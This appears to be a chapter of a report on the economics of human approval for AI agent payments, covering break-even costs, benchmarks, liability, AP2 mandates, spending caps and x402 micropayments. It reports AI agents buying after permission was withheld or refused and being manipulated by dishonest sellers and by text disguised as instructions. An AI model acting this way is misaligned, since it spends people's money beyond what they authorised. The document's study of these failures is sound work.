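*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce interruptions, such as approving a whole plan or a whole session at once. According to the paper, only screening each action by risk promises both few interruptions and high security, but as of May 2026 this method was still confined to academic research. Claude Code's automatic check, the default for many users since August, comes close to this method. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

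That design keeps a person available but removes them from nearly every decision. Even a mediocre automatic check would catch more than a user who approves every request without reading it. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and Anthropic warned against substituting it for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Large payments may therefore still need human review, provided the reviewer actually examines them.

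Companies can check whether human approval is working. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that contain serious errors, which the system stops before they cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues also favour planted errors, and suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. They would separate the reviewer's job from that of anyone who gains from an approval. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance.

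An accounts department could run this kind of test by adding one fake invoice to every few hundred real ones. It would be harder in a consumer wallet, because a customer who approved a fake $200 order might reasonably object that the app had offered it.

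## Whether errors and fraud make approval worth paying for

Human approval is worth paying for if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases of $40 each, and the principal would have refused ten of them after a proper look. A reviewer who catches six of those ten saves $240. If each check takes 20 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, the 1,000 checks cost about $167, which leaves a gain of about $73.

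### The break-even rule

For a single payment, approval pays when

p × d × L > c + w

On the left, p is the chance that the payment is bad, d is the share of bad payments a reviewer catches, and L is the loss the decision-maker bears when a bad payment goes through. On the right, c is the cost of the reviewer's time and w is the cost of the delay.

Dividing by L gives the value that p × d must exceed. If delay costs nothing, the 20-second check costs $0.17, so on a $40 purchase p × d must exceed about 0.42%, or one caught error in 240 purchases. An accountant paid $60 an hour might take five minutes to check a $20,000 invoice, which costs $5, so p × d must exceed only 0.025%, or one caught error in 4,000 invoices. The threshold is lower for the invoice because it costs 30 times as much to check but 500 times as much money is at stake.

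The error rate at which approval becomes worth paying for also depends on what share of bad actions reviewers block. People blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions in Yan's experiment, but only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's.

| | $40 purchase | $20,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | $0.17 | $5 |
| p × d must exceed | 0.42% | 0.025% |
| p must exceed, if reviewers catch 59.6% | 0.70% | 0.04% |
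| p must exceed, if reviewers catch 13.6% | 3.1% | 0.18% |

Waiting for approval can easily cost more than the check itself. If the delay costs an average of $1 per purchase, perhaps because hotel rooms sell out, the threshold for p × d on a $40 purchase rises from 0.42% to 2.9%.

The loss may also be much smaller than the price. A buyer who can return the wrong shoes for $8 in postage loses about $8, so p × d must exceed 2.1% for approval to be worth paying for. The loss may also be larger than the price, as when a factory stops because its agent ordered the wrong part.

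The rule does not account for good payments that reviewers refuse by mistake. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions their tasks required. If each mistaken refusal costs $2 in extra work, that adds about 12 cents to the average cost of a check and raises the threshold on a $40 purchase to 0.71%.

Companies should also count only the bad payments that would get past their automatic checks. If software already blocks nine errors out of ten, human approval is worth paying for only if the losses it prevents from the remaining errors exceed its cost.

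### How often agents make bad payments

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested twelve AI configurations on 80 payment tasks each. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, or about 18%. The agents succeeded in 94% of tasks about keeping to a budget, 85% of tasks involving calculations and 66% of tasks with dishonest sellers.

The best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, each failed one task in 80, or 1.25%, far below the average failure rate. If 1.25% of payments in real shopping were bad and each bad payment lost the full price, reviewers as good as Yan's participants would prevent about 30 cents of loss per $40 purchase, at a cost of 17 cents. Reviewers who caught only 13.6% of bad payments would prevent about 7 cents of loss, less than the cost of the review. On the $20,000 invoice, even those weaker reviewers would prevent $34 of loss for $5.

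One failure in 80 is too few to give a precise rate, and about a third of the tasks involved dishonest sellers, who are probably much rarer in ordinary shopping. Card fraud in Europe costs a few cents per €100 spent. If agents' errors became that rare, checking a $40 purchase would cost more than it saved, even with a perfect reviewer, while checking a $20,000 invoice would roughly break even.

Software could catch many of the 175 failures without human review by comparing each payment with earlier ones and with the listed price. Duplicate payments accounted for 55 of the failures, and payments above the listed price for another 55. If software caught all 110, the failure rate would fall from 18% to about 7%.

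Errors are harder to count when the agent buys something suitable without permission. In Shimizu and colleagues' simulated purchases, the models bought anyway in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person playing the buyer had withheld permission to buy automatically. Those figures overstate p, because a person who wants to be asked may well approve the purchase. The agents' instructions also stated that the user didn't want interruptions.

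The same models almost never broke an explicit price limit. When an otherwise suitable product cost 20% more than the buyer's maximum, they bought it in only 0.4% of cases. They were much worse at declining to buy when product information was missing or contradictory. In 60% of the purchases they made on such information, they had recorded the problem themselves. A written card with each person's rules reduced unauthorised purchases by 35 percentage points on average, but the share of permitted purchases that the agents failed to make automatically rose from 15% to 36%.

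*ShopSimulator* (2026) found similar haste in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, when it shopped for simulated customers. Nearly 80% of its errors at the final step were purchases it made without confirming the details or after the customer had said no. If the payment system required the customer's approval, the agent couldn't make purchases the customer had refused.

Other mistakes, such as slightly overpaying, would get past almost any reviewer. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval. Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market that randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the versions, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item, when the average price was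 about $20.

The participants didn't notice, rating deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. People who can't recognise a poor price afterwards are unlikely to reject it on an approval screen, so d is probably close to zero for this kind of loss. In the same market, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. He would surely have noticed if it had asked him first, so d would have been close to one for that mistake.

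Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found another weakness that an approval screen would hide. The team, mostly from Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for meals or building work among 300 businesses. A purchase counted as successful only if it included everything the customer wanted.

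When several businesses made offers, the agents chose the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time. Giving them 100 search results instead of 3 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A person approving such a purchase would see an acceptable meal at an acceptable price, but not the better offers the agent hadn't considered. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

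Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an agent in charge of a real shop in the company's office. In the first phase it lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, let the agent see what it had paid for its stock, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Losing weeks largely disappeared, though with several changes at once it's hard to tell how much the newer models contributed. The agent still couldn't make payments, so a person checked every purchase.

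Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI manager, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also welcomed a contract to lock in a price for onions in January, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

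The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. A more independent check can do better. Shimizu and colleagues' separate model stopped every purchase made on inadequate information, while the agents' own assessments would have stopped only 60%. A company that replaces human reviewers with a second AI system should therefore measure how many of the first system's errors the second one catches, because the second system's accuracy on errors from other sources may not predict this.

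### Fraud against agents

Ordinary errors happen at some underlying rate, but fraudsters choose their targets, and a trick that works on one agent may work on every copy of it. A low rate of fraud while people approve purchases is therefore weak evidence that fraud would stay low without approval.

Some models handle ordinary purchases well but are easily cheated. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only 27% of the tasks with dishonest sellers. Beam 1.0 passed 85% of the budget tasks and 62% of those with dishonest sellers. A company that tested only ordinary purchases would choose Claude Sonnet 5.5, even though it is easier to cheat.

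Bansal and colleagues tested several kinds of manipulation, including false credentials, fake reviews, alarming claims about competitors and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and some attacks diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

People can also talk an agent into a bad deal. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test its AI shopkeeper. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. They were looking for weaknesses, so the result doesn't show much about how often customers would try this. But a person approving each sale would easily have noticed that the PlayStation was free.

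Fraud by a genuine seller can pass identity checks. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a business with the right web domain and payment address that delivers a real service but charges 30% above its listed price. Six of the benchmark's twenty categories of improper payment have this form. The payment systems the benchmark covers can't reverse a payment after settlement.

The overcharge on an item listed at $40 is $12. The 17-cent human check then saves more than it costs only if p × d exceeds 1.4%, and a reviewer who doesn't know the listed price will catch very few overcharges. An automatic price comparison is cheaper and probably better. Human approval is more useful when detecting the fraud requires facts the software doesn't have, such as whether a company ever ordered the goods on an invoice.

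### Who bears the loss

Payment law mainly protects people from payments they didn't authorise. In the US, the Truth in Lending Act limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts, Regulation E sets the limit at $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, and generally $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it can lose everything a thief takes after that deadline.

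These limits may not help someone whose own agent makes a mistake. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who lends someone a card is liable for that person's spending, even beyond what they agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop it. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to an agent, but it is unsettled whether software counts as a person under that rule. According to PYMNTS, a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase depend on whether they paid by credit or debit card.

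In the EU and the UK, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, if a thief used a lost or stolen card. Customers can lose this protection if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

European and British law also allow refunds of some authorised payments. If a customer authorises a payment through a merchant without knowing the exact amount, and the merchant takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund. That might help if an agent with a broad mandate pays an unexpectedly high price, but not if it pays a normal price for the wrong thing.

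Consumer law fills part of that gap. Shoppers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery, for any reason, so buying the wrong pair of shoes costs them little more than the postage. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates. American federal law gives online shoppers no such general right.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Wagman, who founded a company in this field, calls such purchases "authorized, delivered, and wrong". The agent had permission to pay, and the airline and hotel supplied what it ordered, so a chargeback may well fail.

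It may even be hard to establish what happened. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The AI company has a record of the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it wouldn't expressly require records that connect the different companies' systems.

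Lawyers have identified many other payments that are neither clearly authorised nor clearly unauthorised. Ashfords gives the example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) raises the question of what happens if a consumer sets a limit of £200 and the agent pays £202. Roundtable participants expected lawsuits soon, including some over agents that run up large bills while pursuing exactly what the user asked for.

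At the panel PYMNTS covered, an enforcement lawyer from New York argued that AI providers should bear these losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the wrong weekend, that is probably the AI provider if the user gave clear dates, and the user if the request was just "some time in June". Banks are badly placed to prevent either mistake because they don't see the request. But some participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable worried that banks would still bear most of the burden, since financial regulators can reach them more easily than software companies.

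Ashfords warns that if users bear the loss from every payment their settings technically allow, they will find agents hard to trust. It also warns that useful services may become too expensive to offer if providers bear the loss from every result a user didn't expect. In its July 2026 consultation, the UK government asks whether the rules on consent and liability should change for agents.

### What happens when the loss moves to someone else

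The person who decides whether to require approval will usually count only their own losses. In the $40 example with ten bad purchases per thousand, approval prevents an average of 24 cents of loss per purchase and takes 17 cents of the buyer's time. Changing who bears the loss has these effects:

| Who bears the loss | Buyer's gain from approving | Bank's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
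| Buyer | 7 cents | 0 | 7 cents |
| Buyer and bank equally | −5 cents | 12 cents | 7 cents |
| Bank | −17 cents | 24 cents | 7 cents |

Approval is worth 7 cents to the buyer and bank combined in every case, but buyers want it only when they bear the whole loss. A buyer who can always get a refund has no financial reason to spend 20 seconds checking.

The bank, by contrast, can favor approval even when it isn't worthwhile. Suppose only two purchases in a thousand are bad. Approval then prevents about 5 cents of loss per purchase but still takes 17 cents of the buyer's time, so the bank and buyer together are better off without it. If the bank bears the loss, however, it still gains 5 cents by making the buyer check. A bank's support for approval and a buyer's impatience with it are therefore both weak evidence of whether approval is worthwhile.

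When a seller overcharges by $12, the seller gains what the buyer loses, but this arithmetic counts the buyer's loss as a loss to society. Society loses through the effort people put into cheating and guarding against it, and through honest sellers losing business. Approval can therefore be worth more to a buyer than to society, particularly when the mistake only transfers money.

### The chip card precedent

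Liability can also change how much fraud there is. The card industry used it to make American shops accept chip cards, which are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe because the chip produces a new code for each purchase. Shops had to buy new terminals to read the chips, but most of the benefit went to the banks that issued the cards, because they usually bore the losses from counterfeits.

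In October 2015 the main card networks changed who bears certain losses from counterfeit cards in American shops. If a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the loss generally moved to the shop's side of the transaction. Wagman describes the principle as placing certain counterfeit losses on whichever party hadn't adopted chip technology. Petrol stations, where replacing the equipment was expensive, had until 2021 to upgrade their pumps.

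Suppose counterfeit cards caused losses of $600 a year at one shop, and a chip terminal costing $200 a year would prevent them. The terminal would save $400 a year overall, no matter who bore the losses. Before October 2015, the shop would have paid $200 to save its customers' banks $600. After the rule changed that month, the shop would have saved the $600 itself, which gave it a reason to buy the terminal.

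Card networks could make an AI provider bear the loss from a mistaken purchase above a set amount, such as $500, unless the user had approved it. The provider would then keep asking for approval on large purchases as long as asking cost less than covering the mistakes.

But mistakes by agents are harder to classify than counterfeit cards. A transaction record shows whether a terminal read the chip, while two reasonable people may disagree about whether a hotel 40 minutes from the beach counts as a beach hotel. A rule that depended only on whether the user clicked "approve" would be easier to apply, but it would encourage approval in name only. In Yan's experiment, people in the group that set standing rules had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that the agent carried out. If a click were enough to shift losses to the user, those people would have borne any losses from those 133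 actions.

### Insurance

A clear liability rule also makes insurance easier, because an insurer can price a risk once it knows who bears it. The expected loss on the $40 purchase is 40 cents without approval and 16 cents with it, so an insurer that adds 25% for its own costs would charge 50 cents or 20 cents. The buyer could save 30 cents on insurance by spending 17 cents' worth of time on approval, and so would have a reason to keep checking even though the insurer pays for mistakes. That reason would disappear if the insurer charged everyone the same.

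To set the right price, an insurer needs data on how often agents make mistakes and how many of those mistakes reviewers catch. The trials so far are a weak basis for pricing because researchers chose the mix of tasks and dishonest sellers. Claims from real purchases would be better, sorted by model, type of purchase and whether a person approved it.

Many agents can also make the same mistake at once. Car insurance works partly because one driver's crash usually has nothing to do with another's. A faulty update to a popular agent could cause thousands of bad purchases on the same afternoon, and an insurer that had set its prices as if those errors were unrelated might not have enough money to pay the claims. A single company could face a very large loss. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. A company that couldn't survive such a loss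 has good reason to pay for approval even when it isn't worth the money under the break-even rule, which uses averages.

Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable suggested requiring insurance or staking for larger payments. Staking means setting money aside in advance that others can claim if something goes wrong. They proposed relying on transparency for small payments, since the amounts would rarely justify the expense of insurance or staking.

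## Caps, allowlists and standing mandates

Checking every $40 purchase may not be worth a household's time. The household can instead sign a standing mandate that caps the agent's spending and names the shops it may use. How well that works depends on who checks the limits and whether the household can express what it wants as limits.

### One purchase through Google's protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common format for messages between agents, shops and payment companies. Nawrocki (2026) reports in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that Google gave AP2 to the alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026. Google also released version 0.2, which lets agents buy things while the user is away.

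*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an earlier version in which the user signed three documents, for the intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2 has two, a checkout mandate that covers what the agent buys and a payment mandate that covers the money. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future order, or closed, authorising a finished order at a fixed price. A user who is present signs closed mandates, which amounts to approving each transaction. A user who will be away signs open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones later.

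AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of gold women's sneakers in size 9. If the user is away, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate gives the exact product code and one permitted shop. The payment mandate gives the same shop and a maximum of $200.
2. A separate screen shows these terms to the user, who approves them with a check such as a fingerprint. Software then signs both mandates on the user's behalf. This software can't be a language model, and the agent has no access to the signing key.
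3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed order for $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own digital key. The open mandates specify this key, so a different agent can't use them.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other company that supplies the user's payment details. The credential provider checks the amount and the shop, then issues a payment token for this order.
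6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the order against the user's terms and starts the payment, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order.

The issuing bank then approves or declines the charge as usual. The bank may also receive the payment mandate and a signal that an agent made the purchase. The closed payment mandate contains the amount, the payee and a code computed from the order, but not the order itself. A bank that also receives the open mandate can compare the $199 charge with the $200 ceiling, which it couldn't do in an ordinary card payment. The bank can't tell whether the shoes are a size 9. The shop checks that, because the product code includes the size.

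A buyer who also wanted delivery by Friday would have trouble specifying that in the mandate, because version 0.2 defines a limit on the payment date but not on the delivery date. Companies can add new kinds of limit, but a shop or wallet must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as unmet. A delivery limit would therefore work only with companies that had adopted it.

One of the documentation's examples has the same problem. A user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The $1,000 limit is easy to enforce, but "close to the main stage" is much harder because the standard limit on items works by product code, and tickets that aren't on sale yet may not have codes. A seller unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm, but the tickets may be gone by then.

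AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating agents through the text they read, so they treat the agent as a possible attacker and have other software enforce the limits. The limits cap the loss, but they don't ensure that the terms are sensible. *Whispers of Wealth* points out that a valid signature doesn't show that the information behind a mandate was trustworthy. The agent drafts the terms, and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, notes that in the unattended mode the user signs before the agent assembles the basket. A user who signs without reading gives nominal approval to every purchase the terms allow.

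The checks may also be less independent than they appear in the six steps. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows one company to perform several or all of the roles. If one company supplied the agent, the approval screen and the wallet, no outside payment company would check the spending cap before releasing the money.

### Where the limit is enforced

AP2 is one of several ways to limit an agent. They differ mainly in who can refuse the payment.

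| Who enforces the limit | Example | What they can check | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | A budget in its instructions | Anything the agent can judge | Purchases by a confused or manipulated agent |
| The wallet | An AP2 credential provider | Amount, payee, frequency, running total | Payments made outside the wallet |
| The card network or issuer | An agent token or virtual card | Amount, merchant, total for a period | Wrong items from a permitted merchant |
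| The payer's bank | A variable recurring payment | Payee, amount per payment and per period | Wrong items from a permitted payee |
| The shop | Walmart's Agent Profiles | Its own products and order totals | Orders from other shops |

Instructions to the agent are the most flexible kind of limit, and Shimizu and colleagues found that agents rarely break simple ones, such as a maximum price. A limit outside the agent is more useful against dishonest sellers, who may be able to talk the agent out of its instructions.

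A wallet can keep a single running total of an agent's spending across many shops. According to EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol*, OnePay has joined AP2 as a credential provider and will help agents define spending limits, merchant restrictions and rules for reusing a mandate. But a wallet can't limit what an agent spends using a card number that the user has also saved in a browser the agent can operate.

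Card networks can give an agent its own payment token, which the network can cancel while the card keeps working. An agent can also use a virtual card, which is an extra card number on an existing account. The issuer can restrict it to certain merchants or a maximum amount. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that the payments processor FIS supports virtual cards made for agents, with spending limits and merchant allowlists.

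Card limits are awkward for groceries because the final bill often differs from the total at checkout. Online grocers commonly reserve a little more than the expected price to cover weighed items and substitutions. An agent with a $150 limit might fill a $145 basket, and the card issuer might then refuse the order because the grocer tried to reserve $160.

In the UK, customers can also set limits at their bank. With a variable recurring payment, the customer approves the arrangement once, including a maximum for each payment and for each period, such as a month. The bank refuses any payment that would exceed either maximum. Each permission normally covers one payee, so a household using three supermarkets would need three permissions. Separate permissions are safer than an open allowlist, but they make an overall monthly cap harder to set.

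Walmart plans to enforce spending limits itself. In October 2026 it announced Agent Profiles, which give each AI agent its own profile within a customer's Walmart account. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that customers can approve every purchase or let the agent buy without approval up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

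The agent can't see the card details or change the payment method, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Customers approve every order unless they change the setting, and even then Walmart may ask them to confirm an order within the spending limit. Walmart can judge which orders to check because, unlike a bank, it knows what is in the basket and what the customer usually buys. But the limit applies only at Walmart, so an agent that reaches it can still buy from another shop.

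### A grocery mandate

Suppose a household lets an agent buy groceries from three named supermarkets, with a cap of $150 per order and $600 a month across all orders. If one wallet enforces both caps, the agent can spend at most $600 a month, enough for four orders of $150.

Small differences in how the household sets up the limits can change that figure considerably.

| Limits | Most the agent can spend in a calendar month |
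|---|---|
| $150 per order and $600 a month across all three shops | $600 |
| $150 per order and at least a week between orders | $750 |
| $150 per order and $600 a month, counted separately by each shop | $1,800 |
| $150 per order and one order a day, with no monthly cap | $4,500 in a 30-day month |

The second row comes to $750 because five weekly orders can fall in one month, on the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th. In the first row, the agent could still spend $600 on 31 March and another $600 on 1 April if the monthly cap resets on the first of the month. A cap on spending over any 30 consecutive days would prevent that.

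AP2's budget limit doesn't reset. The credential provider adds each payment to a running total and refuses any payment that would take the total above the maximum. A $600 budget lasts until the agent has spent $600, whether that takes a month or a year. To get a monthly cap, the household could sign a new mandate every month, which would still require far fewer approvals than approving each order.

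The agent is unlikely to waste the whole $600 through poor choices, since someone will probably eat at least some of the food it buys. Fraud could cause a larger loss because supermarkets sell gift cards. A thief could manipulate the agent into spending the full amount on them and passing on the codes, while buying only from permitted shops.

For ordinary mistakes, the mandate compares reasonably well with approval. Suppose the household places four $150 orders a month and 1% of orders are complete losses, so it loses $6 a month on average. Checking each order for two minutes would take $4 worth of time at $30 an hour. If the household caught six bad orders in ten, checking would save $3.60, slightly less than the time is worth. If 2% of orders were bad, checking would save $7.20, which is more than the time is worth.

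### Permitted but unwanted purchases

Now suppose the household goes on holiday for two weeks and forgets to tell the agent. The agent orders $140 of fresh food from the usual supermarket on the usual day, and the food spoils on the doorstep. The order stays within every limit, and it may look safer than average to a fraud detector because it closely resembles previous orders.

A cap low enough to prevent the mistake would also block normal grocery orders. The household could prevent it by giving the agent access to a calendar, or by having the shop ask before the first delivery of each month. Neither would do much to prevent a different mistake, such as buying a cereal that contains nuts for a child who is allergic to them. The cereal might cost only $5, but the harm could be far worse than losing the full $600 that the cap allows.

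A list of permitted products would exclude the cereal. In AP2, the basket must match the user's list exactly. In an example from AP2's documentation, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one particular pair of socks. A basket with the red shoes and the socks meets the terms, but a basket with both pairs of shoes, or with only the red shoes, does not.

This is strict for groceries, because one missing product makes the whole basket invalid. If a list has 30 products, each independently in stock 98% of the time, all 30 will be available only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). The other 45% of the time, the agent would have to ask the household for new terms. If the household names one substitute for each product, and the substitutes are equally likely to be in stock, the chance of filling the list rises to about 99%. But someone must then choose 60 product codes and keep them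 up to date.

The list also covers only one order. Version 0.2 allows a payment mandate to be reused at a minimum interval, such as a week, but its product limit can't be split across several orders. For weekly shopping, the household would have to sign a new list each week or leave the list out. Leaving it out is much easier, but it lets the agent buy anything the three supermarkets sell.

Any mandate is therefore likely to permit some purchases the principal doesn't want and block some the principal does want. Tightening it usually prevents more of the unwanted purchases but also blocks more of the wanted ones, as happened when Shimizu and colleagues gave agents written rules.

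The signed record may not help the household after a purchase. UCP, a related protocol for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. If the agent buys food during the holiday, the shop can prove that the household's terms allowed it.

### Whether mandates relieve the pressure

Mandates could satisfy most of the demand for speed, which would make it easier to keep approval for everything else. Suppose a household makes 40 purchases a month, 36 of them routine, and approving each one takes 20 seconds. A mandate for the routine purchases saves 12 minutes a month. Dropping approval for the other four would save only another 80 seconds, and those four are probably the ones the household most wants to check. In the game between two shopping companies, a company that dropped approval altogether would then take few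 customers from a rival that offered mandates.

Some of the commercial interest seems to be in routine shopping. A Walmart speaker in *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), a transcript of a talk to investors, calls weekly purchases such as laundry detergent chores and suggests putting them "on autopilot". But people also want speed for unusual purchases. Google illustrates AP2's unattended mode with limited-run tickets that an agent buys the moment they go on sale. Tickets can be expensive, and a user can't first spend weeks building trust in the agent through small orders.

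Mandates may instead lead gradually to open authority, because people raise the cap whenever nothing goes wrong. If the household raised its $600 cap by 10% after every month without a problem, the cap would reach about $1,880 after a year with no problems. If it also halved the cap after each month with a problem, problems would have to occur in about 12% of months, or roughly one in eight, to keep the cap level in the long run. With a more reliable agent, the cap would keep rising.

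Raising the cap for a reliable agent can be sensible, but a year without apparent problems is weak evidence of reliability. If the chance of a serious problem were 10% a month, about 28% of households would still have none in a year. Those households would have tripled their caps for an agent that causes, on average, more than one serious problem a year. Small orders are also a poor test of how the agent would handle large ones, and a higher cap makes it a more attractive target for fraud. People often fail to notice that they have paid a poor price, so some months only look uneventful.

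If people raise caps only to avoid interruptions, caps should settle a little above normal spending. A household that spends $500 a month gains some convenience by raising its cap from $400 to $600, because the agent no longer has to stop and ask, but it gains almost nothing by going from $600 to $1,880. Caps might go higher if a company suggests a generous figure and users accept it without much thought, or if users choose a very high cap at the start so that they never have to think about it again.

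Earlier experiments fit both possibilities. Most of Yan's participants who set standing rules chose to be asked about each purchase, but users of Claude Code let it work without approval more often as they gain experience. Neither result shows how people change a spending cap over time. A wallet company could find out by tracking the ratio of each user's cap to their actual spending over a year or two. If the ratio levelled off, mandates would probably be relieving the pressure. If it kept rising among users whose spending hadn't changed, that would support the idea that mandates lead to open authority.

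Agent Profiles could provide another test of the premise that companies gain an advantage by dropping approval, because customers at the same shop choose between approving each order and setting a spending limit, and EconoTimes reports that agents see the same prices as people. If most customers kept approving every order, that would count against the premise, though not conclusively, since approval is the default and many people never change a default. Customers who tried a spending limit and then went back to approval would be better evidence.

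Expiry dates can slow any drift towards open authority. AP2's specification recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and the mandates in the sneaker example expire after an hour. A monthly grocery mandate would give the household twelve chances a year to reconsider the cap. Many people would probably approve the renewal without thinking if the screen showed only a higher suggested cap and a button, but a list of last month's purchases might help the household notice the food that spoiled.

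Even if every household kept its cap low, mandates could make it easier for a court to reinterpret a law requiring approval. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes signed mandates as a durable record of consent. A company could present that record as proof that the customer had approved every purchase within the mandate's terms.

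## Machine payments too small to approve one by one

A 20-second check costs about 17 cents of a person's time, whether the payment is $40 or one cent. Even if every one-cent payment were bad and the reviewer caught them all, each check would save only a cent. A quicker check would still cost more than it saved. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* puts the cost of a 5-to-15-second confirmation at 3 to 10 cents, valuing time at $25 an hour.

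Agents make micropayments, or payments of cents or less, mostly to other programs. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the largest category is paying to use AI models, followed by data and search services. Approving each payment individually would not be worthwhile at any error rate, but thousands of them can add up to a significant loss.

### How an agent buys a one-cent price

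In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets a program pay as part of an ordinary web request. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s for future payments for web pages. Visa says fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, so websites turned to advertising.

CoinGecko, which tracks cryptocurrency prices, sells data through x402 to buyers who have no account with it, as Leffew (2026) announced in *CoinGecko turns crypto market data into an onchain, pay‑per‑use utility with x402*. Each request cost one cent when the service was new. Combining CoinGecko's instructions with the payment flow that Coinbase describes, an agent that needs the current price of a token gets it like this:

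1. The agent's software requests the price from CoinGecko's server.
2. The server sends back the 402 code, along with the charge, the address to pay and the accepted currencies.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for one cent in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. The software then repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, which is a company that handles the blockchain side of the payment, checks that the authorisation is valid.
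5. The server prepares the data, and the facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
6. The server delivers the price and confirms the payment.

According to Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the money. No person appears in any of the six steps. CoinGecko's *Instant Access to Crypto Prices & Market Data with x402* advertises that the service needs no "human intervention". The company has since halved its price to the half a cent per request listed in its *Pay-Per-Use Crypto Data (x402)*. At that price, a 20-second human check costs about 33 times as much as the data.

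Recording a payment on a blockchain also incurs a fee, which the facilitator usually pays. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that in August this fee came to about a fifth of a typical agent payment on Base, the Coinbase blockchain that carries much of this traffic.

### Paying by the session

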